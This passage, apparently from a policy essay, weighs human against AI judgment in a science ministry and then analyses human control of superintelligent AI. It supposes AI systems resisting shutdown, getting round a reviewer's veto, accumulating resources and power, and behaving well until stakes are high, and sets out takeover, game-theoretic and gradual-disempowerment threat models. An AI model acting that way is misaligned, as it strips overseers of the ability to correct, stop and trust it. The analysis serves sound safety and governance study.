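At a correlation of 0.3, a council that gave its own estimate half the weight would make the variance 55 per cent higher than that of the machine's estimate alone. Variance rises equally fast on either side of the best weight, so human input starts to make the estimate worse at twice the best weight, which is 21 per cent in this case. A one-fifth say, which a senior scientist might consider modest, is roughly at that limit.

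Intuition is a poor guide to how much weight people should give their own judgment relative to a machine's. People know their own reasons in full but often see only the machine's conclusion, and they seldom have a record of how often they and the machine were both wrong on the same question.

A yes-or-no choice is harder still because it allows no compromise between the two answers, so somebody has to decide when to overrule the machine. In the earlier test of 400 pairs of proposals, the AI adviser and the council disagreed on 80, and the council was right on 36 of those. A referee who could always tell which side was right would score 86 per cent, so the council has a good deal of knowledge that the adviser lacks. But a referee who tossed a coin would score 76 per cent, slightly worse than the adviser's 77. Overruling the adviser improves the score only if the overrulings are right more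 than half the time.

### What happened to chess partnerships

Chess players have worked longer than almost anyone else with machines that can beat them. After Deep Blue defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, Kasparov promoted a form of chess in which players could consult a computer. "Freestyle" tournaments followed, open to any combination of people and chess engines. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* gives the time limits as 60 to 90 minutes a side plus 15 or 30 seconds a move, which left players time to compare several engines' suggested moves.

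Two amateurs with ordinary computers won the 2005 chess event. *AI in Chess* (2026) quotes Kasparov's conclusion that a weak player with a machine and a good process was better than a strong computer alone, and also better than a strong player with a machine and a worse process. Engines at the time still misjudged some long-term plans, so players and engines made different mistakes.

As engines improved, those differences shrank. *AI in Chess*, an informal compilation, dates the end of the partnership era to about 2014. Human input has lasted longest in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and the rules allow engines. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* describes players using engines to research openings, and rejects the idea that the engine does all the work.

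Nearly all games at the top of correspondence chess are now draws, and people disagree about what this means. In the discussion *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess*, one commenter would remove the human and spend the money on computing. Another replied that the draws are weak evidence, and that the real test would be to play a champion's set-up against an untouched engine run by a novice. That seems right, but if an engine can draw from any sound position, a human partner can add very little.

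Human-computer chess teams stayed useful for about 17 years after a machine beat the champion. In medicine that period may have been much shorter, at least on one test. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that doctors could improve September 2024 models' answers to health questions by editing them. By April 2025, the newest models' unedited answers were better than the doctors' own, and editing no longer helped. An AI graded the answers, though it agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other.

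### Experiments with people and AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of scores. On average, human-AI teams scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two did better alone.

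That average combines opposite results. Teams of people and AI did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying pictures of birds. On the reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time and the team 69 per cent. On the birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time and the team 90 per cent. People made the final choice in over 95 per cent of the systems studied, and Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to trust the AI.

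Those experiments mostly predate language models. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, human-AI teams beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, teams fell short of the better of the two, people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. Teams did better where people and AI handled separate parts of the task, though the researchers caution that other features of those experiments might explain this.

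Trials with doctors fit this pattern. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with a language model scored 76 per cent and those without scored 74 per cent, while the model alone scored 16 points more than the unaided group. In a later trial with 70 clinicians, *From Tool to Teammate*, the AI wrote a commentary on where its diagnosis and the clinician's differed. Clinicians working with the AI were 82 to 85 per cent accurate, compared with 75 per cent with ordinary resources. The AI alone scored 90 per cent, though its lead over the teams could have been due to chance. Better design had closed most of the gap, but the trial still gave no sign that clinicians improved on the AI's accuracy.

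Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, got a better result by not having doctors make the final choice. They collected 40,762 diagnoses from doctors on 2,133 cases and combined them with those of five language models, using weights based on past accuracy. The five models together outperformed 85 per cent of the doctors, yet adding even one doctor's list of diagnoses made the combined diagnosis more accurate. When a model left out the correct diagnosis, an individual doctor included it 30 to 38 per cent of the time.

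The best of those GPT-4-era models left out the correct diagnosis in 34 per cent of cases. A doctor who caught a third of those misses could add at most 11 percentage points. If a newer model missed only 5 per cent, the same doctor could add less than two points.

How people and AI communicate also matters. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions on maths, physics and morals, first alone and then in conversation with an AI. People alone were right 55.5 per cent of the time and GPT-4o alone 71 per cent, and people working with it did better than either. People improved even on questions that the AI couldn't answer by itself. In a second dataset, 1,621 people received fixed advice from an AI and couldn't question it. They captured only 21 to 38 per cent of the gain they could have made by always choosing correctly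 between their own answer and the AI's. On every question where the AI was wrong, they did worse than people without it.

This is the best recent evidence that people can add something to a stronger machine, though GPT-4o is now an old model. Riedl and Weidmann also found that skill at working with AI is partly separate from skill at working alone. The office should therefore choose reviewers by how well they work with the machine, and the best ones may not be its most distinguished scientists.

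*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) measured the correlation between the forecasting errors of people and GPT-5. It was 0.96 on ForecastBench questions and 0.22 on forecasts of 43 social science experiments. Telling GPT-5 to argue against the obvious answer lowered these correlations to 0.50 and −0.34, but most other instructions made little difference.

The best bots and the professionals on Metaculus are now roughly equal in accuracy. When two forecasters are equally accurate, the formula gives each half the weight, which lowers the variance by a fraction (1 − *r*)/2. The reduction is 39 per cent at a correlation of 0.22 but only 2 per cent at 0.96.

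In Byun and Wilder's data, an easier improvement was to rescale people's forecasts to fit the actual outcomes. On ForecastBench, this cut their squared error by 70 per cent, to well below GPT-5's unadjusted error, and adding GPT-5's forecasts then brought no further improvement. In the social science experiments, rescaling halved the error, and adding GPT-5's forecasts reduced it by less than a further 3 per cent. An office should correct each side's predictable errors before it calculates any weights, especially since the formula assumes there are no such errors.

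### How to defer on questions of fact

Philosophers disagree about whether somebody with a more reliable adviser should drop their own reasons or keep weighing them. On the first view, which Linda Zagzebski defends for human experts, adding one's own opinion to a better one only makes it worse. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, extends this view to machines and rejects it. He argues that people who stop using their own reasons lose their expertise and can't tell when the machine has failed. He would have people defer by default, but hold back in any of these cases:

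- the question lies outside the field in which somebody has validated the machine;
- there is evidence that the machine is biased or keeps making the same error;
- a comparably reliable person or machine disagrees;
- the user has evidence that the machine probably didn't consider.

Under the weighting formula, each side seems to be right in some cases. If human and AI errors are correlated enough, the best weight for human judgment is zero, and people should drop their own view. If the correlation is lower, their judgment is worth including, but only at the proper weight. Anyone who would weight their own view equally with the AI's should leave it out entirely.

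Lange's last exception is the easiest to abuse, because people nearly always think they know something the machine missed. The office can test such a claim by giving the machine the evidence. If a council member has visited a laboratory and seen that its best team is about to leave, the machine should have that information before it makes a recommendation. If the information changes the recommendation, the visit was valuable, but the member no longer needs to overrule the machine. If it doesn't, the member should have to explain why the evidence deserves more weight than the machine gave it.

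### What people know about their own aims

Some disagreements would remain even if both sides had every fact. Suppose the machine ranks energy research above research on rare diseases because energy research would benefit more people. A minister who gives priority to the worst-off could accept all its forecasts and still reverse the ranking. The weighting formula doesn't apply here, because no later outcome, such as a final bill, could show which ranking was right.

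Most recommendations mix forecasts with value judgments, so the office should have the machine separate them. The office could ask for the likely results of each option, who would gain or lose, and how the ranking would change if effects on the worst-off counted twice as much. The council can then challenge the forecasts, and the minister can decide how much each result matters.

People know some things about their own aims that a better thinker may not know. Patients know which symptoms they would accept in exchange for a longer life, and a town's residents know whether they would rather have a laboratory or a park. A machine can learn much of this by asking, and might eventually predict people's answers better than they can. People are also often wrong about what will make them happy.

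People form some of their aims by deciding, so their part in a decision can be more than supplying information. A country choosing between a space programme and cleaner rivers may have no settled preference until its citizens have argued about it. A machine could predict how the argument would end, but the prediction wouldn't commit anyone to the result. People who had taken part might also accept a loss that they would resent if it were imposed on the basis of a forecast.

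### Whether to defer on moral questions

A machine might also be better at moral reasoning. It could notice that an office's policies on animal experiments and patient trials contradict each other, or that a funding rule harms people nobody had thought about. People have long disagreed about whether to take a human adviser's word on moral questions, and the same question arises with a machine.

The philosopher Alison Hills argues against taking moral claims on trust. She thinks what matters is understanding why an act is right, which includes being able to apply the reason to a new case, and that nobody gets this understanding from being told the answer. David Enoch replies that when a decision might wrong other people and a more reliable judge is available, refusing to defer to that judge puts those people at greater risk. He thinks it would be self-indulgent to let them bear that risk for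 the sake of one's own moral understanding.

Enoch's argument seems stronger for a minister than for a private person, because so many other people bear the consequences. But it depends on knowing who the more reliable judge is. We can check a forecaster's predictions against what happened, but we can assess a moral adviser only by the opinions of people who may share its errors. Some philosophers also deny that there are moral facts independent of what people value. If they are right, a "better" moral thinker can only be better at working out what follows from somebody's values, and someone would still have to tell the machine whose values to use.

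Reading the machine's arguments doesn't fully solve the problem, because people may find them persuasive whether or not they are sound. In an experiment with 18 moral dilemmas, reported in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), AI recommendations that came with reasons moved people's judgments about as much as pressure from other people did, and recommendations without reasons had less effect. People are generally reluctant to let AI make moral decisions, according to *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), but this reluctance may not protect them from being swayed.

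For the science plan, the machine is most useful as a critic. It can point out contradictions and overlooked victims, and make the best case for several positions. The minister should write down a provisional judgment before consulting it and say afterwards which argument changed that judgment.

### Who has the right to decide

The political philosopher David Estlund objects to rule by experts on the grounds that knowing better doesn't by itself give anyone authority over other people. Voters can remove a minister who spends their taxes badly, and the people a decision affects can demand an explanation from someone who has to answer for it. These reasons for keeping a person in charge concern legitimacy, and they would hold even if the minister's choices were somewhat worse than a machine's.

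The office should keep the argument about legitimacy separate from the one about accuracy. Accuracy justifies a human role only while people improve the result, and a new model could end that within a year, but legitimacy doesn't depend on test scores. If the office defends the minister's role by saying that ministers have better judgment, it will have no defence left when a test shows that they don't.

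People can delegate some decisions without making them illegitimate. Parliaments let central banks set interest rates within a mandate that politicians wrote and can change. A minister could similarly let a machine allocate small grants under published aims, with a right of appeal and an end date. But a minister's signature adds little legitimacy if the minister can't explain the decision or had no practical way to refuse it.

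Where human decisions are less accurate, the office should estimate and publish how much worse the outcomes are. Voters may accept ministers choosing programmes by their own judgment if it means two fewer successes in every hundred, but they might prefer to delegate the choice if it means thirty fewer.

### How review turns into routine approval

A reviewer who checks a reliable machine finds almost nothing wrong, week after week. Careful reading starts to look like wasted time, and the queue grows. Overruling the machine is also personally risky, since a reviewer who wrongly overrules it will have to explain the mistake, while one who approves a bad recommendation can blame the machine.

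Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether reviewers notice when an AI malfunctions. They had 48 doctors and final-year medical students classify heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's advice. The AI was right on 90 per cent of the first ten recordings, and its accuracy then fell to 60, 50 and finally 0 per cent. At the start, the participants scored 81 per cent, which was worse than the AI alone. By the end they scored 58 per cent, below what people managed unaided. Afterwards, only six mentioned that the AI had got worse, though when asked directly, 18 said they had noticed.

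Half of the participants had to make their own judgment before they saw the AI's, which is a common safeguard. In the last block, they scored 52 per cent, while the others scored 65 per cent. The first group's unaided accuracy had stayed steady, but their confidence in it had fallen, apparently because the AI kept contradicting them. The office should still collect independent judgments, but record them and combine them by formula so that reviewers can't abandon a correct answer.

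Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent, and inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent.

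Reviewers may also lose the skill that makes their review useful. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Eric Poon of Duke Health as saying of clinicians, "When the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable." Nabil Chehade, a surgeon, said at the same meeting that he had once worried about young surgeons who couldn't open an abdomen, until better technology made that skill less necessary. His example is reassuring about doing the work but less so about checking it, because reviewers need the skill for as long as anyone relies on their review.

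A low rate of overruling isn't proof of decay, since an excellent machine needs few corrections. It becomes a warning when it falls below the machine's known error rate. If an audit finds 5 errors in every 100 recommendations and reviewers change only 1, they are missing at least four fifths of the errors. Other signs are easy to collect:

- Reviewers spend as long on a two-page renewal as on a 200-page laboratory proposal.
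- Their written reasons repeat the machine's wording.
- They overrule less often when the queue is long.
- Their scores on unaided cases fall from year to year.

The most direct way to check human review is to plant errors. The office could slip 30 faulty recommendations into a year's work and remove them before anyone acts on them. If reviewers caught 24 last year and 12 this year, the review has become less effective, even if the paperwork is in order. A target for overrulings would be a poor remedy, because reviewers could meet it by rejecting sound recommendations.

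### A rule for each decision

The office can sort the decisions in its plan by what they depend on. If a decision depends on aims, or if legitimacy requires a person to make it, people should decide alone, using the machine's forecasts as information. If it depends on facts, the office should measure the errors that people and the machine made on past cases, then calculate how much weight human judgment should get in a combined estimate. It should combine the two judgments if that weight is reliably above zero, and otherwise defer to the machine.

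Deferring to the machine while keeping a veto suits decisions where a wrong approval does far more harm than a wrong refusal. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 safety plans that the machine approves are dangerous. Reviewers catch 10 of them but also block 49 sound plans, causing a delay each time. If one dangerous plan does as much harm as 50 delays, the veto prevents harm equal to 500 delays while causing 49. If reviewers get worse and catch only 1 of the 20 dangerous plans, while still blocking 49 sound ones, the veto barely breaks even. The veto should let people stop an action but not substitute their own choice, and Lange's four exceptions are reasonable grounds for using it. Whether people could enforce a veto against a machine that resisted it is a question about control.

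| Decision in the science plan | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How much to spend on each national aim | Decide alone | Depends on values, and voters can remove the minister |
| Which proposals in a field will succeed | Combine | The council is nearly as accurate and makes some different mistakes |
| Whether a project's budget adds up | Defer | People add nothing, and a second program can check the sums |
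| Whether a laboratory's safety plan is adequate | Defer with a veto | A wrong approval costs far more than a delay |
| Which programmes continue after year five | Combine for the forecasts, then the minister decides alone | Mixes forecasts with a choice of aims |

These are starting positions, and the office should recalculate the weights after each annual test. To do that, it needs fresh human judgments, including on decisions it has already handed over to the machine, so it should have people judge a random sample of those cases without seeing the machine's answer.

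## Judging whether people can stay in control

The office's veto over laboratory safety plans is useful only if the machine stops when a reviewer says no. Ordinary software stops, and a consultant has to stop when the contract ends. A machine well past the threshold might find a way around the veto, or the office might come to depend on the machine so heavily that nobody dared to use the veto.

### Three powers

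People who control a system can set its aims, check its work, and stop or reverse what it does. They can lose one of these powers while keeping the others.

The minister sets aims by telling the machine what counts as success. If the minister asks for more citations, the machine might fund fields in which scientists cite each other heavily. It would have followed its instructions, but the minister wanted better science. Staff who could check the work would notice the shift, but if they had no power to stop it, they could only complain. People who have an off switch but can't check the work don't know when to press it.

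Stopping a machine also doesn't reverse what it has done. If it has wrongly closed a doctoral programme, the office can switch the machine off in a minute, but the supervisors may already have taken jobs abroad.

People can lose control of a machine that they are still able to turn off, if turning it off would do too much harm. Say the machine assesses 600 funding proposals a month and the staff could assess only 40 without it. Turning it off would leave 560 proposals a month unread, and within a few months laboratories would run out of money. This loss of control can happen without anyone intending it, and turning the machine off for a few minutes as a test wouldn't reveal it.

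### From higher rank to lost control

Writers on AI are often quick to conclude that an AI more capable than people would be beyond human control. An older *Superintelligence FAQ* quotes Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, as calling superintelligence "something approaching absolute power". Genewein and colleagues, including Legg, are more careful. They write that progress far beyond the human level wouldn't make AI omnipotent, or guarantee that it could cure ageing or restore the climate.

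Written out in full, the argument has six premises:

1. A machine becomes more capable than people at the kinds of thinking that matter.
2. Those kinds include the ones that bring power, such as strategy, persuasion and weapons research.
3. The machine makes plans in pursuit of aims and carries them out.
4. Its aims differ from people's by enough that it would do better if people couldn't stop it.
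5. It can act on its aims, because it has money, computers, machinery or people willing to help.
6. Nobody, including the owners of other machines, can stop it in time.

If all six premises are true, people lose control, perhaps permanently. The first follows from the definition of superintelligence, and so does the second if the definition covers a broad enough list of tasks. The other four need separate support, because the most capable thinker in the world might have no aims, or exactly the aims its makers intended, or no connection to anything outside its own computer.

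Carlsmith states some of these extra conditions explicitly in his version of the argument. According to *investigating the role of agency in ai x risk*, he requires "agentic planning", which means making and executing plans based on models of the world. He also requires "strategic awareness", which means that those models show fairly accurately what the system would achieve by gaining power over people. He adds that developers will have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems. These incentives support the premise that the machine can act, because an owner who wants a useful agent will give it accounts, passwords and staff, as the science office probably would.

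Small disagreements about each premise can produce a large disagreement about all of them together. Someone who gives each of the last five an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all five together a 33 per cent chance, while someone who gives each a 50 per cent chance should give all five 3 per cent. Neither figure is the total risk of losing control, since people could also lose it even if some of these premises are false.

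### Where a machine's aims come from

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend the premise about aims in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Developers adjust billions of numbers in a modern AI until it behaves well in training, rather than writing its aims line by line, and many different aims could produce the same good behaviour there. The book compares this with human appetite. Evolution favoured ancestors who sought energy-rich food, but their descendants enjoy sweeteners that contain almost no energy. Similarly, a machine trained to be helpful might develop an aim that coincided with helpfulness only during training.

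A superintelligent machine could resist human control without disliking anyone. Gaining resources, staying in operation and improving itself would be useful for almost any final aim, an idea researchers call "instrumental convergence." *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) gives the example of a machine built to clean a factory, which will do its job better if it can amass supplies. It will also clean more if nobody switches it off.

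This is a good reason not to treat polite behaviour in training as proof of good aims. It is weaker evidence that the aims would differ enough to make people and machines enemies. Human tastes have drifted from what evolution favoured, yet most parents still look after their children. Yudkowsky and Soares expect even small differences to become disastrous once a very capable machine pursues its aims as far as it can, so they want governments to ban superintelligence. Their case is most convincing for a machine far more capable than people. An adviser slightly more capable than the council, with slightly wrong aims, may just give some bad advice.

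### How far ability becomes power

Bostrom's 2014 book describes an extreme form of the premise that nobody could stop the machine. A system has a "decisive strategic advantage" when its lead is large enough to take control of the world. That lead must be over everyone, including rival machines, whereas definitions of superintelligence compare a machine only with people. Ten equally capable machines could all be superintelligent without any of them having a decisive strategic advantage.

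Whether one machine pulls ahead depends partly on how quickly AI goes from matching people to far surpassing them. If the leading developer is three months ahead and this transition takes five years, rivals will be close behind throughout. If it takes two weeks, the leader will finish before rivals start.

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell compares the position of people facing superintelligent AI with that of gorillas. Gorillas and humans share ancestors, but gorillas' survival now depends on what humans decide. Humans wanted the land and mostly didn't set out to harm the gorillas. The comparison shows how a less capable species can lose control of its future without anyone planning it.

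People, though, design and train AI systems and own their power supply, whereas gorillas had no such control over humans. People also had roughly modern brains for a very long time before they had much power over gorillas. That power came from tools, accumulated knowledge and large organisations. A machine can get the knowledge by reading, so it wouldn't need as long to gain power, but at first people would still own the tools and run the organisations.

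Yudkowsky and Soares think it is a mistake to demand an exact account of how a superintelligence would win. A beginner who plays a chess engine can't predict its moves but can predict the result. But chess gives both sides equal pieces. An engine can beat many amateurs after giving up a knight, but no engine can win with only a king. So the resources people give a machine may matter as much as how well it thinks.

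In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a tool that people can keep control of without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They argue that the important question is about power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment, rather than intelligence. In their newsletter of the same name, they say that human ability comes largely from mastering tools, including AI. They add that many limits on an AI system lie outside it, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, a better algorithm doesn't give a system the authority to sign a cheque. In a set of slides, Narayanan predicts that most future work will consist of specifying what AI should do and controlling it.

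These outside limits are real, and they are the best reason to reject the idea that being the most capable thinker leads directly to power. But people chose most of these limits and can change them. The bank requires a human signature because somebody wrote that rule, and a manager who wants faster payments can drop it. Narayanan and Kapoor write that the limits are external "and should be", and they call their view as much a prescription as a prediction. A planner who relies on their prediction therefore also has to help keep the limits in place.

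AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the boldest users will determine how quickly AI spreads, while Narayanan and Kapoor's examples come from the most cautious. Hospitals have been slow to adopt complex tools for predicting sepsis, but one study found that 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The project worries most about AI companies, governments and armed forces, which have strong reasons to remove limits early.

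Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that superintelligence, as usually conceived, is a coherent idea. AI Futures Project replies by comparing intelligence to size. It is unclear whether a 40-foot snake six inches wide is larger than a person, but a jumbo jet certainly is. This seems a fair answer for a machine that is far ahead of people, but for one that has only just crossed the threshold, it doesn't settle which people it must outperform, at which tasks, or by how much.

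Two of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions concern abilities that bring power. They expect AI not to do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. AI Futures Project sees no reason for forecasting ability to stop at the human level, since each generation's best forecasters have surpassed the last. The best bots now match a professional team on Metaculus, so the forecasting prediction has barely held so far. The persuasion prediction may be true and still offer little protection. An AI could obtain a larger budget by making the spending sound good for the country, without having to persuade a minister to act against anyone's interests.

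Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) have since developed this position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will still spread only as fast as people and organisations change. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on tasks with checkable answers and its results on open-ended ones. In their first trials, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents wrote. Both points make a sudden loss of control less likely, because people would have time to respond and machines would still be weak at the long, messy tasks that taking over would require.

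Kapoor and colleagues don't want to keep every obstacle. For example, AI may find new medicines quickly, but clinical trials still take years, so they ask whether regulators could make trials faster. But some delays are also safeguards. A slow approval process makes patients wait, but it also gives people a chance to discover that the AI was wrong. Planners who remove such a delay should decide who will check the AI's work instead.

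### Whether a stronger machine would take everything

Thompson accepts nearly all the premises but disputes the conclusion. He imagines a superintelligence that doesn't care about people and wants zinc, which people own. It can buy the zinc or steal it. He uses game theory to model which it would choose as people's position gets worse.

| People's position | What the machine does | When this happens |
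|---|---|---|
| They can punish theft | Trades | Punishing costs people less than the theft would |
| They can't punish theft but can move to a rival machine | Takes a limited share | The machine is patient enough |
| They can neither punish theft nor leave | Taxes them | The machine is patient enough |
| The machine has only one chance to take from them | Pays in advance | It values later goods highly enough |

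The taxing case borrows from the economist Mancur Olson's theory of autocrats. A ruler who takes everything this year leaves people with no reason to produce next year, so a secure ruler takes less. Write *S* for what the machine gains in the year it takes everything, *s* for what it gains in each later year, and *T* for its yearly gain from taxing. Let *d* be the value it puts on a gain next year compared with the same gain now. It prefers to tax if:

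*d* ≥ (*S* − *T*) ÷ (*S* − *s*)

If taking everything brings 100 units of zinc now and 20 a year afterwards, while taxing brings 60 every year, a machine would do better by taxing if it values next year's zinc at more than 50 per cent of this year's. A machine that values it at 90 per cent would therefore tax. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan.

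When the machine has only one chance to take what people produce, they protect themselves by producing just enough to live on. Stealing then gets the machine almost nothing, so if it wants more zinc, it has to pay for it before people produce it. According to the model's payoffs, these people end up better off than those whom a patient machine taxes, although Thompson presents their position as worse. The result depends heavily on people being able to refuse to work. Billions of them would have to refuse together, and the machine would have to be unable to force them.

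Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three failures at once: people can't punish the machine, they can't leave, and it is impatient. That conclusion also assumes that the machine gets less zinc after driving people out than it would by taxing them. If it can run the mines itself, taking everything might bring 100 units now and 70 a year afterwards, both more than the 60 it gets from taxing. It would then take everything however patient it was. Thompson defends his assumption with comparative advantage, saying the machine would have better uses for its attention than mining. But as with Yudkowsky's horses, people's work might be worth less to the machine than the land and energy they use.

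A machine's patience is also uncertain. If it expects a 60 per cent chance each year of losing its position to a newer model, it can value next year's zinc at no more than 0.4 times this year's, which is below the cut-off of 0.5. Competition between machines could therefore make theft more likely, even though it also gives people other machines to turn to. Some designers want AI to care only about the short term, so that it won't seek power or resist being switched off. Thompson argues that if such a machine became powerful anyway, it would have less reason to hold back.

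He also considers a machine that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for example through pollution. He suggests that people might pay it to stop if the terms were easy enough to agree on and enforce. But they would have to offer something useful to it, and people can make little that would be useful to a self-sufficient machine.

Even where the model works, it mostly shows how people might survive after losing control. People don't set the aims of a machine that taxes them, and they can't stop it. Thompson says a patient machine might enslave people and give them healthcare and education because healthy slaves produce more. People can make the machine obey their laws only in the first case.

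### Losing control without a takeover

Thompson's machine treats people well for as long as it needs what they produce. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply similar reasoning to existing institutions and reach a much darker conclusion, because they expect those institutions to stop needing what people produce. In their account, losing control requires neither a machine with hostile aims nor a sudden jump in ability.

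"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people to work, think, fight and pay taxes, so one that badly neglects them eventually fails. The importance of this dependence is easy to miss because nobody has seen a society without it. As machines replace people in these roles, institutions depend less on people, and people find it harder to steer them deliberately.

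American consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending, and labour has received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century. If machines do the work, less money goes to workers, and firms have less reason to make what workers want. Each firm still has good reasons to replace workers with AI. AI is easy to copy, it isn't subject to the taxes and rules that apply to employees, and firms that wait for human approval fall behind. Expecting this change speeds it up. If a science office cuts doctoral places in year two because it expects machines to do the research by year six, it will have fewer scientists in year six and a greater need for machines.

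People could become richer while this happened. If their income grew by 2 per cent a year in an economy growing by 20 per cent, after ten years they would be 22 per cent richer, but their share of total income would have fallen by about four fifths. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. The disempowerment becomes absolute if machines bid up the price of land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

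Culture has depended on people to spread its ideas, so an ideology that destroyed its believers usually destroyed itself too. Machines that write, recommend and read could keep such an ideology going without human believers. A small early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text entered later models' training data. Other companies' models would then imitate the character after a few lines of prompting.

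States have needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that depends on its citizens' earnings has a reason to educate them, and police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues point out that states funded by oil have less need to listen to their citizens. A government funded by taxes on AI companies and policed by machines would have even less need to listen.

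Oil states give this argument some support, but they don't all fit it. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and still is. Strong institutions can apparently outlast a government's need for its citizens' money, which is a reason to strengthen them early. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its ministries and police, so oil has removed only part of the government's dependence on its citizens.

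One institution may not be able to correct another, because influence passes between them whether or not it helps people, and trouble in one can spread to the others. For example, a government could tax the AI companies and distribute the money to citizens. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would make citizens dependent on the state just when the state stopped depending on them. The companies could also use their wealth to lobby against the tax.

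People might well notice that they were gradually losing control and still fail to act, because a country that kept human officials and workers could lose ground to one that replaced them with AI. In *Gradual disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues suggest limits on AI's autonomy, taxes on AI revenue, faster democratic procedures and AI delegates that argue for individual people. They expect limits to be mostly stopgaps, since people will try harder to get round a rule when the forbidden use is more valuable. They say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to prevent the whole process.

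*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming, sometimes implicitly, that AI progress will continue uninterrupted. If progress stopped for twenty years while people still did a third of the important work, institutions would need them and would have time to adapt. The assumption looks reasonable for the next few years, but Kulveit and colleagues' scenario depends on the much stronger claim that machines will eventually replace people in almost every role.

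The scenario is also hard to test because it has no single culprit or decisive event. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) makes this point and concludes that much of the risk management has to happen after AI has spread, by governing how society uses it and making sure people's needs are met.

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, thinks people are more likely to lose control gradually than to be outwitted by one brilliant machine. In *the mistake of conflating intelligence*, he argues that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. A president is powerful because millions of people accept the office as legitimate, while Richard Trevithick, who built the high-pressure steam engine, died poor. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else as firms ordinarily do. Some readers replied that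 a single AI can already act as a group, because it can copy itself and its copies can share memories.

His point should change what a planner watches for, because people can give a machine authority and trust one useful step at a time. In the science office, the machine might begin by summarising proposals, then score them, then award small grants. Universities would learn to write their proposals for it. By year eight the minister would still sign every large award, but would have no other source of advice and no staff who remembered how to do the work.

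### How people govern experts abler than themselves

People already depend on doctors, engineers and lawyers who know far more than they do. They manage this dependence mostly in four ways, each of which works for a reason that may not apply to machines.

**Rival advisers.** A patient who doubts a surgeon can ask another. This works because two surgeons seldom make the same mistake, and the second gains nothing by covering for the first. Past the threshold, the second adviser would have to be a machine too. Suppose two machines each answer 5 per cent of yes-or-no questions wrongly. If their errors are independent, comparing their answers reveals 95 per cent of the first one's mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, it reveals fewer than 10 per cent. The office should therefore care more about whether its advisers have different developers, training data and owners than about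 how many advisers it has.

Rivalry between AI systems is also a weaker safeguard when no human can follow the argument. When two scientists disagree in front of a minister, each can explain the other's mistake, and the minister can often tell who has the better case. Two AI systems might do the same at first, but as the subject gets harder, the minister becomes more likely to side with the more persuasive one.

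People can judge a machine by its track record without understanding how it thinks, as they do with investors. Machines can also build up records much faster than people can. If a machine makes 1,000 recommendations without a serious error, people can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate on such cases is below about 0.3 per cent. But at the same confidence level, three successful ten-year strategies would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 63 per cent. Each record also covers only one version of the machine, and developers replace versions several times a year.

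A machine's good record means less if the machine might have aims of its own. A dishonest cashier may handle small sums correctly for years and steal only when a large one comes in. AI Futures Project compares a superintelligence with different aims to a spy rather than a common fraudster. An office can deal with fraudsters through ordinary computer security, such as good passwords and filters, but an intelligence service also has to worry about whether its staff are loyal, because no set of rules will stop a skilled spy. For this reason, the forecasters support control measures for machines near the human level but expect those measures to fail later.

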